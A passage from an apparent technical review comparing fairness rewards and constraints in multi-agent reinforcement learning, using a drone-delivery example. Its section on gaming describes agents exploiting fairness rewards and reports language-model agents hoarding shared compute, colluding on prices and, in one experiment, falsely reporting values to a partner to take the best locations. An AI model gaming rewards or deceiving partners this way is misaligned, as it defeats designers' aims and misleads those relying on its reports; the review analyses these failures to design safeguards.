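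If the payments and charges are summed, these rewards favoured sharing. Under the first reward, an agent that held the resource for all 100 steps would earn the team 2 points for each of the first 10 steps and 1 point for each of the other 90, or 110 in total. Two agents that took turns and wasted 10 steps on handovers would earn 180. So the learning algorithm failed to find the better policy.

The hand-written penalty helped little because it was the same for a gap of 11 as for a gap of 90. HypRL's reward could differ between such gaps, which may explain its advantage. A hand-written penalty proportional to the gap would have been a stronger comparison, but none of the four rewards had one.

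The same study compared HypRL with a hard rule, but on collisions rather than fairness. Two agents had to reach their goals across a map. One version used a shield, a program that blocks moves that would cause a collision. The table gives the average number of steps and collisions per test for the same learning algorithm.

| Map | No shield: steps, collisions | Shield: steps, collisions | HypRL: steps, collisions |
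|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0, 0.19 | 17.4, 0 | 7.6, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5, 0.28 | 75.2, 0 | 11.9, 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0, 0.01 | 11.5, 0 | 12.5, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3, 0.20 | 33.5, 0 | 23.2, 0 |

The shield prevented every collision, while HypRL's agents still collided on two of the four maps. Those agents reached their goals much sooner than the shielded agents on three maps, but the shield may not have caused that difference. HypRL's agents were also much faster than the unshielded agents on those maps, so they probably learned better routes from HypRL's reward. Combining that reward with the shield might have produced short routes without collisions, but Hsu and colleagues did not report that combination.

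### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A comparison of the two approaches on service fairness should use a simulated fleet with too little capacity for all its tasks, and classes that differ in value or location. Otherwise, as with CEDA's patients, the classes may receive similar service whatever the reward. The running example, with a floor of 25% for class B, would do for a first test. The best plan then earns 160 points, so both methods have a known target.

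All versions should use the same learning algorithm, network, amount of training and measure of unfairness, and should pay for unfairness at the same moments. The designer could then compare:

- a fixed weight chosen by trial and error
- a multiplier that adapts during training
- a fixed weight equal to the adaptive multiplier's average late in training
- a multiplier that follows the values recorded in another adaptive run, whatever service class B gets
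- a quota of 10 visits a day for class B.

If a fixed weight copied from the multiplier works as well as the multiplier itself, the constraint's benefit is that it finds the weight. If the fixed weight fails but replaying the multiplier's recorded values works, the gradual change in the weight matters. If only the adaptive version works, the weight has to respond to the fleet's behaviour.

A penalty on the shortfall drops to zero once class B reaches its floor, while the usual Lagrangian term keeps rewarding additional B tasks. The designer should therefore test both the fixed and adaptive versions with each form of penalty. Otherwise, an effect of the penalty's form could be mistaken for a benefit of adaptation.

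The comparison should also match the level of fairness. In the Fair-GNE results, one method had 96% task success with a fairness index of 0.33 and another had 86% with an index of 0.89, so we can't tell which loses less success at the same level of fairness. Testing a range of weights and thresholds would let the designer compare total value at the same service rate for class B. Both methods should get the same number of trial runs for tuning, because one expected benefit of a constraint is saving the time spent searching for a weight.

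Three to five training runs per setting are too few to reliably detect occasional starvation. If a method starves class B in 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that five runs will show no starvation. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%. The results should list each class's service rate in every run, since an average of 25% could mean that class B is served at 25% every time or that it is fully served in one run out of four and not at all in the others.

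The designer should test the adaptive version both with the multiplier frozen after training and with it still changing, because some fleets meet their floors only while the multiplier is changing.

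## How do fairness rewards fail, and how do learning agents game them?

A fairness reward stands in for what the designer wants, and agents can sometimes raise the reward while making the real outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let R(π) be the return on which a policy π trains, and U(π) the return the designer actually cares about. The reward is open to gaming if there are two policies with

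R(π′) > R(π) but U(π′) < U(π).

They prove that when agents can randomise freely among their actions, a reward is safe only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the designer's aim, or if one of the two rates every policy equally. Other safe rewards can exist if the agents must choose from a finite list of policies. The theorem covers ordinary rewards, which add up over steps, but it suggests that most fairness rewards can be gamed in principle. Whether agents will game them depends on the agents and how they learn.

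Agents can respond differently to the same penalty. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated warehouse, where one agent fetched items and another packed them. The packer lost points whenever it was idle. A packer running on Gemini 2.5 Flash left its post to fetch items in nine of ten runs, while one running on GPT-4o mini never did. Huang and colleagues count leaving the post as a failure, although it may have sped up the orders. The agents read the scoring rules in a prompt and had no training on the task, and both models have since been replaced by newer ones.

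### Equal because everyone is served badly

If the fleet in the running example serves 6 of 60 A tasks and 4 of 40 B tasks, both rates are 10% and every measure of spread indicates perfect equality. A reward that also counts the value of served tasks normally avoids this outcome, because serving 60% of each class is just as equal and yields a much higher reward.

Levelling down can raise the reward when the fleet can't do more for the worse-off class. Suppose B tasks need a refrigerated drone, and the only one can make four deliveries a day. The other drones serve 56 A tasks, so the rates are 93% for A and 10% for B. The fleet can narrow the gap only by serving fewer A tasks. Dropping one loses 3 points but reduces the plain gap penalty by λ/60, so once λ exceeds 180 the best policy drops 50 of them. The day's value falls from 172 points to 22, with no benefit to class B. With the squared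 penalty, the weight of 144 that earlier gave class B exactly 50% would cut the number of A tasks served in this example from 56 to about 43.

A constraint can do the same damage. If the designer requires the two rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other, the fleet can serve at most nine A tasks. Neither a floor for class B nor a penalty on its shortfall gives the fleet a reason to withhold service from class A. CoRe-MARL has another safeguard, an extra penalty when the network meets less than 60% of demand.

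Trained agents show some sign of levelling down. In the hospital simulated by La Malfa and colleagues, agents trained under the setting with the smallest gap between patient groups also treated about a third fewer patients than agents trained without the penalty. Chance may explain part of that drop, so the example is only suggestive.

### The easiest tasks in a class

A service rate counts every task in a class equally, however much work it takes. Suppose 20 of the 40 B tasks are nearby and take one visit's worth of time each, while the other 20 are across a river and take three. If the designer sets a floor of 50%, the fleet can meet it by serving all the nearby B tasks, which leaves time for 40 A tasks and earns 140 points in total. Serving half of each group would take 40 visits' worth of time and reduce the total to 80 points. A policy that maximises value will therefore serve none of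 the tasks across the river.

A constraint that sets a minimum service rate for a class of tasks doesn't stop agents from skipping the hard ones, because they can meet the minimum by doing the easy ones. A reward based on service rates has the same flaw. The designer can split the class into easy and hard tasks and set a minimum for each, but only if someone has noticed what makes the tasks hard.

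Weighting tasks by the work they need helps less. A floor of 50% of class B's 80 units of work would require 40 units, and the nearby tasks make up only 20. The fleet could still meet the floor by serving every nearby address and only about seven of the distant ones. The weights should also be estimated beforehand, because if they depended on the time a drone spent, flying slowly would raise the score.

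This example shows only that easy-task picking is possible. But the same incentive makes a fleet neglect a whole class, and trained agents have done that repeatedly.

### Paying the penalty as a price

Agents can accept a penalty whenever breaking the rule is worth more to them. Flat penalties are especially prone to this. Suppose the fleet loses 30 points on any day when it serves fewer than 10 B tasks. Serving 10 normally lowers the value of its work by 20 points, so it complies. On a stormy day, each B delivery takes as long as two A deliveries, and serving 10 would lower the value by 50 points. The fleet accepts the 30-point penalty instead, and then has no reason to serve even one B task. A penalty for each missing task would at least preserve some incentive to serve B tasks.

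Huang and colleagues observed agents paying such a price. Three language-model agents each had a ten-hour job to run on one processor, which was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. When this was free, agents A and C tended to promote each other and use up the cheap hours, leaving agent B unable to finish. With a fee of $80, A and C still promoted each other at first but stopped sooner, and there were fewer failures. The fee was small compared with the $480 an agent saved by running its second stage in the cheap period. There were only six trials.

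Agents trained by reinforcement learning may do something similar. In Ekpo and colleagues' resuscitation experiment, teams with a fixed fairness penalty settled into roles where one agent did all the useful work, although a faulty baseline might also explain that result.

An average constraint avoids the problem by raising the multiplier until agents no longer gain by breaking the constraint. However, designers often cap the multiplier to keep training stable. Once it reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, and agents will still break the constraint if they gain more than they lose. In the running example, class B gets no service until the multiplier passes 2, so with a cap of 1.5 it would never be served. A hard rule avoids this because agents can't break it.

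### Exploiting when the score is paid

Rewarding improvement can encourage agents to let service get worse so that they can improve it again. Suppose the fleet gets a 50-point bonus each day that class B's service rate is higher than the day before. Over a long operation, the best policy is a seven-day cycle in which the fleet serves no B tasks on the first day, one on the second, and so on up to six, then returns to none. This earns an average of 217 points a day, compared with 180 for ignoring class B. The fleet serves an average of three B tasks a day, a service rate of 7.5%.

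Agents would gain nothing from the cycle if the bonus were proportional to the improvement and an equal decline brought an equal penalty. But, as with potential-based shaping, the bonuses and penalties would then cancel in the long run, and the best policy would leave class B unserved. Rewarding the current level of fairness avoids both problems but creates another. Suppose the reward at every step includes 100 times Jain's index of the service rates so far. After three A tasks and two B tasks, both rates are 5% and the index is 1. Delivering another A task lowers the index to 0.98, which loses 2 points per step until the next B delivery. If that delivery is ten steps away, a drone carrying an A parcel can avoid losing 20 points by hovering until then.

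A better reward would score fairness over the whole run, or over windows long enough that single deliveries hardly matter. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) criticise existing reward shaping because it often rewards fairness at each moment and neglects the full run. But long windows still let the fleet put off serving class B until near the end.

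Constraints have the same timing problems. A constraint on the monthly average allows three weeks of neglect, and one on Jain's index at every step would encourage hovering. Timing flaws also occur in published rewards, such as CEDA's reward for a delivery, which rises when a waiting patient gets worse. The bonus cycle and the hovering drone are only possible in principle.

### Free-riding on a shared fairness reward

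When agents have their own rewards, a fairness term shared by the team can be too weak to change what any of them does. Suppose ten drones belong to different operators. Each drone earns the value of its own deliveries plus a fairness reward that is the same for everyone. If a drone serves a B task instead of an A task, it loses 2 points of delivery value, and each of the ten drones gains 0.5 points from the fairness reward. The team gains 3 points overall, but that drone ends up 1.5 points worse off, so each operator would rather leave the B tasks to the others.

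The conflict disappears if all the drones train on the team's total, but each drone then has trouble telling how much it contributed. With separate rewards, the designer can give the drone the full 5 points that its delivery added for the team. With a constraint, adding the multiplier to the reward of whichever drone serves a B task gives that drone a reason to act, but using it to penalize all the drones equally for the fleet's shortfall encourages free-riding.

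Huang and colleagues tested language-model agents in a situation with the same structure. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power and could each request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the system multiplied each one by

(20 / total requested)².

When all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, but an agent that alone dropped back to 4 would get 1.2. Asking for the maximum gives an agent the most computing power, whatever the others do.

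Some agents refused to lower their requests even though they received reports after every round. Prompts that put avoiding the cutback first, or gave no order of priority, reduced the waste but didn't eliminate it. Charging each agent for the computing power it takes from the others would address the incentive directly, since the agent that raises its request to 8 gains 1.6 units while the others lose 4.9.

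Another remedy is to make agents care about one another's results. Xu and colleagues calculate how much they would have to care in a two-player game, where each player maximises

log(own payoff) + α log(other's payoff).

Suppose two delivery companies are meant to share the unprofitable B tasks. Each earns 3 if both do their part and 2 if neither does. If only one does, it earns 1 and the other earns 5. By their formula, doing one's part is stable once

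α ≥ (log 5 − log 3) / (log 3 − log 1) ≈ 0.47.

At that level, however, neglect is also stable, because a company that starts serving B tasks while the other does not does worse. Neglect stops being stable only when α exceeds about 0.76. A designer who sets α just above the first threshold could still end up with two companies that do nothing for class B.

### Necessary tasks that nobody wants

Self-interested agents can also leave work undone when tasks carry different rewards. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three language-model agents had to divide three steps of a project. Each could claim one step, and the project succeeded only if every step had exactly one agent within five rounds. The prompts described the agents as reward-seeking but also included an instruction to consider the system's interests, and there was no fairness term. Each step is like a task class with a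 single task, so the results concern service more than workload.

The experiment had six conditions with three trials each:

| Reward per unit of time for the three steps | Prompt said that an unassigned step means failure | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | No | 2 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | No | 1 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 1 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 0.67, 1 and 1.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| 1.25, 2 and 0.25 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
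| 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25 | Yes | 3 of 3 |

Half of the 18 trials failed. With the warning, one of six trials failed when the steps paid fairly similar rates, and five of six failed when some steps paid very little. If pay had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

Huang and colleagues report that agents delayed claiming the poorly paid steps, waiting for others to take them. The failure count alone can't confirm this, because a trial also failed if two agents insisted on the same step. In both cases, an agent left without a step would have earned more by taking a poorly paid one, but each waited for another to give way.

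A multiplier raises the reward for unclaimed tasks, so self-interested agents may refuse them until the reward rises. If every drone refuses B tasks while the multiplier is low, the multiplier rises and they all receive a larger reward when they accept. An adaptive constraint is more vulnerable to this than a fixed bonus, which doesn't respond to refusals.

Language-model agents have kept prices high in a similar way. Huang and colleagues had three sellers, each with a cost of 10, compete for a buyer over ten rounds. The sellers could message one another, but no prompt told them to cooperate. In 4 of 15 runs, they raised their prices or kept them high, sometimes reaching 15. In task allocation, rotating the unpopular tasks by a hard rule would keep agents from bargaining over them.

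Self-interested agents may also misreport what they know. In a further experiment, one agent could see the value of every location and reported these values to a partner that couldn't see them. Its first goal was the team's score and its second was its own score. Across eight runs, 72 of its 128 reports were false, and it often understated the value of the best locations and then took them itself. A fairness reward or floor based on the agents' own records of whom they have served would be vulnerable to the same behaviour. The designer should count deliveries independently, for instance through confirmations from recipients.

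### Contracts that equalise outcomes

A designer who can't control self-interested agents may still control how they are paid. Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) study this in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, where a learning program called the principal offers every agent the same share of what it collects and keeps the rest. The agents differ in ability, which the principal can't observe. The principal learns more slowly than the agents, so they have time to respond to its offers before the offers change.

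The fairness term subtracts the variance in wealth from the principal's profit. If the variance covered only the agents, it would be zero when they all earned nothing, which is levelling down again. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore include the principal's wealth. A principal that took everything would then be far richer than the agents and incur a large penalty. If nobody earned anything, the variance would still be zero, but the principal would also have no profit.

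They tested the contracts on a game in which two agents collect coins, and each coin is worth more to one agent than to the other. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all parties are equally wealthy.

| Principal's objective | Equality | Total wealth | Poorest agent's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 0.20 | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| None (fixed share) | 0.95 | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Profit plus 12 × agents' rewards | 0.85 | 43.0 | 6.9 |
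| Profit minus 1 × variance in wealth | 0.99 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The variance penalty gave the most equal result without lowering the total, and weights of 0.75 and 1.25 worked nearly as well. The altruistic objective in the third row was more sensitive to its weight. Raising it from 12 to 15 made the outcome more equal but cut total wealth to 21.2. A fixed share came close to the best contract on every measure except the poorest agent's wealth. That agent did better still without a principal, earning 18.0, because the wealth was then divided between two parties instead of three.

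These results concern fairness between agents, and the same contract wouldn't solve the problem of unwanted tasks. In the fifth condition of the project experiment, the best step yielded eight times as much reward per unit of time as the worst. Giving the agents 50% or 80% of every reward would leave that ratio unchanged. A contract that protects task classes has to give agents a higher share of the reward, or a bonus, for the neglected class.

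### When the people submitting tasks lie

Task owners can also game the system. If a fairness reward gives extra priority to class B, the owner of a class A task has a reason to label it as B. This mislabeling is deliberate, unlike the under-reporting of building problems in poorer districts, but both cause the fleet to act on false information about need.

Dehghan and colleagues studied task owners who lie about their tasks' value, duration and resource needs. In the study, a learned rule charges the owner of each task it accepts. Each owner tries to maximize the task's value minus the payment. If owners ask for too little time or too few resources, the task fails and they still have to pay.

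Dehghan and colleagues searched for profitable lies under two networks without full safeguards. They tried about 20 reported values, combined with changes to the duration or to one resource:

- For an unconstrained network, at the worst checkpoint during training, a profitable lie existed in 43% of the situations they audited. The average gain was 35% of the highest possible task value.
- For a network constrained only so that a higher reported value never hurt, the figures at its worst checkpoint were 29% and 22%.

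After training, the search found no profitable lies for either network. This offers limited reassurance, because the unconstrained network had learned to accept every task that fitted and charge nothing, so there was nothing to gain by lying. It had become a first-come-first-served rule, which achieved 89% of the upper bound on total value.

The value-only network starved a class of low-value tasks in four of five training runs. In those runs, Jain's index of 0.50 and the total value together imply that the other low-value class also got almost no service. The network reserved capacity for valuable tasks, but its total value was still lower on average than under first-come-first-served.

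### How monotonicity removes the incentive to lie

The remedy in this study combines a monotone network with a payment equal to the lowest value the network would have accepted for a task with the same reported duration and resource needs. In a monotone network, reporting a higher value can never turn acceptance into refusal, and reporting a longer duration or greater resource needs can never turn refusal into acceptance.

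Suppose the rule accepts a six-hour task if its reported value is at least 6. An owner whose task is worth 10 pays 6 and gains 4. Reporting 20 changes nothing, because the payment doesn't depend on the reported value, and reporting 5 would get the task refused. An owner whose task is worth 4 could get it accepted by reporting 10, but would then pay 6 and lose 2, so neither owner can gain by misreporting.

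The payment is essential because, even under a monotone rule, the first owner would report 6 instead of 10 if owners paid whatever value they reported.

Monotonicity in duration prevents another lie, overstating how long a task takes. Suppose a non-monotone network set the threshold at 9 for six-hour tasks and at 6 for twelve-hour tasks. The first owner, whose task takes six hours, could ask for twelve, pay 6 instead of 9, and leave the machine idle half the time. Under a monotone rule, the threshold for the longer task is at least as high, so asking for too much time never saves money.

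Dehghan and colleagues build this property into the network. They reverse the scales for duration and resource needs so that a higher number always favours acceptance. The network computes weighted sums of these inputs, with only positive weights, and combines the sums by taking smoothed maximums and minimums. Raising an input can't lower any of the sums, so it can't lower their maximum or minimum. A separate, unrestricted part of the network processes the time and the free capacity, which the owner's report doesn't affect.

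Because the threshold has no simple formula, a program finds it by repeatedly narrowing the range that could contain it. Rounding errors could make a longer task slightly cheaper than a shorter one, so the program adds a tiny amount for each extra unit of time or resources.

This approach resembles a hard rule, because the property holds whatever the network has learned. A penalty for violations would only discourage those that came up in training. The full safeguard didn't reduce performance. The monotone network reached 97.8% of the upper bound on value, and no network that was monotone in all the reported quantities starved a class.

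Monotonicity doesn't guarantee fair service, though. A rule that accepts only tasks worth at least 10 is monotone and gives owners no reason to lie, but it never serves classes whose tasks are all worth less. The proof also assumes that owners can't misreport when their tasks arrive and that each owner interacts with the system only once. If a fairness rule tracks how much service it owes each class, an owner with many tasks could submit requests just to change that record. A designer who adds class priorities must also verify class labels, since the proof doesn't cover lies about them.

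### Searching for hidden failures

A team with good average scores may still behave unfairly in situations that rarely come up. Wang and Xie's FairTest searches for such situations in a trained team. It measures fairness between agents with Jain's index of their rewards and counts a run as a failure if the index is at or below 0.67 or 0.80, depending on the environment.

FairTest works like selective breeding. It starts with thousands of random runs and keeps those that look most promising. To create variants, it returns to a recorded moment in a run, slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the team continue from there. It also splices two runs at points where the team's situation was similar. It then selects the best candidates and repeats the process.

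FairTest uses two scores to decide which candidates to keep. The first is a separate model's prediction of whether the run is fair. The second measures how undecided the agents were between their possible actions, because a small disturbance is most likely to change the outcome when agents are undecided. FairTest adds Jain's index as a third score when it chooses the next generation.

Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents trained with two standard algorithms, IQL and QMIX. The table gives the average number of failures over ten searches.

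| Environment | Algorithm | Random testing | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | IQL | 84 | 1,127 |
| Covering landmarks | QMIX | 96 | 1,055 |
| Collecting food | IQL | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Collecting food | QMIX | 4,707 | 19,403 |
| Chasing prey | IQL | 883 | 4,523 |
| Chasing prey | QMIX | 433 | 1,931 |

FairTest also found more failures than three more sophisticated testing methods. In the chasing environment, most of the improvement came from filtering the candidates. Without the filter, FairTest found 1,046 failures under IQL and 469 under QMIX.

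FairTest deliberately creates variants of unfair runs, so the failure counts don't measure how often the teams behave unfairly, and many of the failures may be near-copies of one another. In the chasing environment, however, the failures occurred in 82–89% of the regions into which Wang and Xie divided the possible states, compared with 45–57% for random testing.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the stated budget of 18,000 runs per search. Three rounds with 7,500 initial candidates each would need at least 22,500 runs, and the food-collecting counts exceed 18,000 too. FairTest may therefore have had more runs than its competitors.

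Some of the failures may not matter much. In the chasing environment, an agent's reward is the negative of its distance to the prey. If the three agents' average distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, Jain's index is 0.60, which counts as a failure. If each agent is one unit farther away, the index is 0.98 and the run passes, although the gaps between agents are the same and the team is doing worse.

Wang and Xie say the teams were trained for total reward and mention no fairness term, so these failures are not reward gaming. But the method could test teams whose reward includes one. To test service fairness, the search should look for runs where the worst-served class has a low service rate, and it should vary the agents' positions and where and when tasks appear. Teams trained under a constraint on averages need such tests too, because a policy can meet the required minimum on average and still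 starve a class in some runs.

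## What happens to each approach when capacity or demand changes?

A designer sets a fairness weight or floor for the conditions in a simulator, but real fleets lose drones to storms and repairs, and demand varies. CEDA, the medical delivery system, reached 97% of patients in its training environment and 70% in a more realistic flight simulation. In the running example, a squared-gap penalty with a weight of 144 and a 50% floor for class B both led to 40 A tasks and 20 B tasks a day, but they lead to different allocations once the fleet's capacity changes.

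### A shortage in the running example

Suppose repairs cut the fleet's capacity from 60 tasks a day to 40. If the fleet serves b tasks of class B, the gap between the service rates is

(40 − b)/60 − b/40 = 2/3 − b/24.

Each B task still displaces an A task and lowers the total by 2 points, so the best plan under the squared-gap penalty still leaves a gap of 1/6. The fleet now serves 12 B tasks and 28 A tasks under that plan, for 96 points. Under the floor, it must still serve 20 B tasks, which leaves 20 visits for class A and lowers the total to 80 points.

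| Capacity | Squared gap, weight 144: rate A, rate B, value | Floor of 50% for B: rate A, rate B, value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 87%, 70%, 184 | 100%, 50%, 200 |
| 60 | 67%, 50%, 140 | 67%, 50%, 140 |
| 40 | 47%, 30%, 96 | 33%, 50%, 80 |
| 20 | 27%, 10%, 52 | 0%, 50%, 20 |
| 10 | 17%, 0%, 30 | impossible |

When capacity falls, the squared-gap penalty lowers both classes' service rates by one percentage point for each lost visit, and class B reaches zero first because it started lower. The floor puts the whole loss on class A, so at a capacity of 40, class B gets better service even though it is less valuable. When capacity grows to 80, the floor gives all 20 extra visits to class A, while the penalty splits them between the classes.

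A surge in demand has similar effects. If class B doubles to 80 tasks a day and capacity stays at 60, the floor requires the fleet to serve 40 B tasks, which cuts class A's rate to 33%. Under the penalty, the fleet serves about 26 B tasks, so class B's rate drops to 33% and class A's to 57%.

Adjusting the weight doesn't always restore the old result. At a capacity of 40, no weight on the squared gap can return class B to 50%, because the penalty is already zero when both classes are at 40%. The earlier penalty on class B's shortfall below 50% would still keep class B at 50%, as the floor does.

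The earlier hard rule about two-day waits would be even harsher, because the 40 class B tasks that pass the limit each day would now take up the whole fleet and leave no capacity for class A.

These figures are for a fleet that has learned the best plan for its new capacity. A policy trained only at a capacity of 60 might behave very differently.

### When no plan meets the floor

The fleet can't meet the floor below a capacity of 20, even if it serves only class B. A multiplier that keeps adapting after deployment, as in the state-augmented methods described earlier, helps as long as some plan satisfies the constraint, but it keeps rising if none does.

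Suppose the multiplier is just above 2 when capacity falls to 15 for 30 days, and the step size is 0.06, as before. The fleet serves 15 B tasks a day and no A tasks. It is 5 tasks short of the floor each day, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 a day and ends at about 11. When capacity returns to 60, the multiplier takes eight days to fall below 2, and during those days the fleet serves all 40 B tasks and only 20 A tasks. Giving B priority makes sense if the missed B tasks are still in the queue. If they have expired, class A loses service without any benefit to the people whose tasks were missed.

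Large multipliers can also disrupt training. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), a study of robot control, points out that many learning algorithms become unstable when the values they estimate get large or swing widely. The remedy there is to rescale the objective so that the two weights stay bounded, for instance as

(value + λ × service) / (1 + λ).

This keeps the numbers manageable, but when the floor can't be met, the weight on value still shrinks towards zero. Capping the multiplier helps class A more after the shortage. With a cap of 3, the fleet in the example would return to serving class A after one day instead of eight, though class A would still get nothing during the shortage.

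### Floors that loosen

Naderi Alizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022), in *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, let the floor itself give way. Their system decides which phone users each radio transmitter serves and at what power. Every user has a minimum data rate, but users with poor reception may be unable to reach it. The training method therefore chooses a slack zᵢ for each user and charges for it:

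maximise total rate − (α/2) Σᵢ zᵢ² subject to rateᵢ ≥ floor − zᵢ.

A larger α makes loosening more expensive. Some slack always satisfies the constraints, so the problem is never impossible.

This tests service fairness between individual users instead of classes. With 40 users and four to ten transmitters, the method gave the worst-served users (the 5th percentile) clearly higher data rates than three standard methods, though two of those achieved a higher average rate. The average slack was smaller in networks with more transmitters, so the floors tightened as capacity grew.

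Naderi Alizadeh and colleagues also took policies trained with four transmitters and 40 users and tested them, without retraining, on networks of up to ten transmitters and 100 users. The policies still performed well, but every network had ten users per transmitter, so the test doesn't show whether they can handle a heavier load.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extend the idea to learning agents in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The designer sets a penalty for loosening each constraint, and training adjusts the policy and the thresholds together. It settles where the reward gained by loosening a threshold slightly more equals the added penalty. They prove that such a point exists under mild conditions, and that their two algorithms converge to an optimal combination of policy and thresholds.

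The running example shows that a floor of this kind need not change with load. Raising class B's rate by one percentage point takes 0.4 of a task and loses 0.8 points. With α = 400, the floor settles at 30%, where loosening it by another percentage point would also lose 0.8 points. The floor is 30% at capacities of both 60 and 40, because in each case a B task displaces an A task worth 3 points.

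The floor falls in a shortage only if serving a class B task means giving up more points from class A. Suppose the values of A tasks range evenly from 5 points down to 1, and the fleet serves the most valuable first. Each B task then displaces a more valuable A task in a shortage than it would with more capacity, so the floor is 39% with a capacity of 60 and 29% with a capacity of 40.

A designer can get a more predictable result by tying the floor to capacity, say 50% at full strength and proportionally less below that. At a capacity of 40, the floor would be 33%, which leaves class A at 44% and yields about 93 points. The fleet can always meet this floor. The floor should depend on the number of working drones, because if it depended on the number of completed tasks, the fleet could lower it by completing fewer.

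### Penalties and priorities

Machine controllers also have to act when they can't satisfy every constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) describes the common solution for controllers that plan several steps ahead, which is to add slack to the constraints and a penalty proportional to the slack. If the penalty is steep enough, the controller uses slack only when a violation is unavoidable.

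Constraints that involve only the machine's own actions, such as a ban on flying over a school, don't need slack because the controller can always obey them. In contrast, a fleet can't always serve half of class B. The paper also states that slack only keeps the planning problem solvable and does not make a violation safe.

In the running example, a steep proportional penalty gives class B absolute priority. With a capacity of 15, the fleet spends every visit on class B to keep the shortfall small. To prevent this, the designer can rank several smaller requirements:

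1. Serve 25% of class B.
2. Serve 25% of class A.
3. Serve 50% of class B.
4. Maximise value with whatever capacity remains.

The program first meets the first requirement as closely as it can, then holds that result fixed while it works on the second, and so on. With a capacity of 15, the fleet serves 10 B tasks and 5 A tasks. With 30, it serves 15 of each, and with 40, it serves 20 of each. There is always a best plan, and anyone can see the order of the requirements. The drawback is that a tiny improvement in one requirement outweighs any loss in those below it.

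A system can also relax the deadline instead of the service rate. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) considers a robot with several subtasks, each with its own time window. When the robot can't complete them all on time, the method extends the windows or drops subtasks, keeping the total relaxation as small as possible. Because it minimises a total, it doesn't rank the subtasks strictly and could sacrifice one to help several others. A delivery fleet could use the same approach to extend a two-hour deadline to three hours for everyone in a class instead of abandoning some of them.

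### Steering a finished policy

Retraining a fleet for every change in conditions may be too slow or expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the original policy unchanged and adjust its choices as it runs. A second network, the critic, learns from recordings of the original policy, with some random actions mixed in. It estimates how much each action would improve a generalized Gini score, given what each party has received so far. The adjusted probability of action a is proportional to

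π(a) × exp(λQ(a)),

where π(a) is its original probability, Q(a) is the critic's rescaled score and λ is the strength of the adjustment.

For example, suppose a drone would choose an A task with probability 0.9 and a B task with probability 0.1, and the critic scores them −1 and +1. The probability of choosing the B task rises to 0.45 with λ = 1 and to 0.86 with λ = 2. An operator can change λ at any time. Changing the welfare function would require a new critic but not a new policy.

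The method multiplies the original policy's action probabilities, so it can't introduce an action whose probability is zero. This matters for a fleet trained on total value, which may have learned to ignore class B almost completely.

Siddique and colleagues tested the method on single agents that receive reward from several sources, which resemble task classes. One test simulated two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. The adjusted policies kept the two populations more even than the original policies did and achieved the largest minimum populations. In the other two tests, an agent collected three types of resource in a four-room maze, and an agent harvested four crops. The table gives the total reward, followed by the reward from the worst-served type.

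| Test and algorithm | Original policy | Adjusted policy | Trained for welfare from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, PPO | 290, 0.03 | 296, 0.22 | 280, 57 |
| Maze, A2C | 281, 0.18 | 269, 0.33 | 257, 2.8 |
| Maze, DQN | 286, 0.31 | 287, 0.25 | 286, 0.24 |
| Crops, PPO | 700, 0.01 | 804, 0.03 | 483, 52 |
| Crops, A2C | 600, 0.01 | 695, 0.02 | 614, 0.00 |
| Crops, DQN | 530, 0.09 | 639, 0.22 | 619, 0.05 |

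The adjustment didn't solve the problem for the worst-served type in any of these six cases. In the crop test with PPO, it reduced the dominant crop's share of reward from almost 100% to 90%, but the worst-served crop still yielded almost nothing. The critic was probably trained on too few recordings of the agent reaching that crop to guide it there. Training for welfare from the start did solve the problem with PPO, though with a lower total, but not with DQN and barely or not at all with A2C. The totals for all three crop policies rose after the adjustment, so the original policies can't have been optimal even for the goal they were trained for.

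### Separate estimates of value and fairness

Another way to keep the weight adjustable is to learn value and fairness separately. Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, study teams whose actions a central program chooses from the agents' scores, as in GIFF. They compare three ways to learn scores that include fairness:

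- **Joint:** one network learns the weighted sum of value and fairness. Changing the weight means training a new network.
- **Split:** one network learns value and another learns fairness. The program combines them as (1 − β) × value + β × fairness, so an operator can change β at any time.
- **Fair-only:** a network learns fairness and the program combines it with an existing estimate of value. The operator can change β here too.

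The five tests measure fairness between agents by the variance in what they receive. Each table cell gives the team's total reward, then the worst-off agent's reward. For the first test, the second figure is instead the worst-off agent's share of the resource, where an equal split would be 20%. FEN and SOTO are earlier fairness algorithms.

| Test | Joint | Split | Fair-only | FEN | SOTO (Gini version) |
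|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resource, some agents more profitable | 58, 16% | 64, 12% | 63, 15% | 60, 15% | 60, 15% |
| One job, four agents | 96, 22 | 96, 22 | 96, 23 | 100, 0 | 91, 11 |
| The same job on a grid | 88, 17 | 89, 18 | 62, 13 | 95, 0 | 81, 5 |
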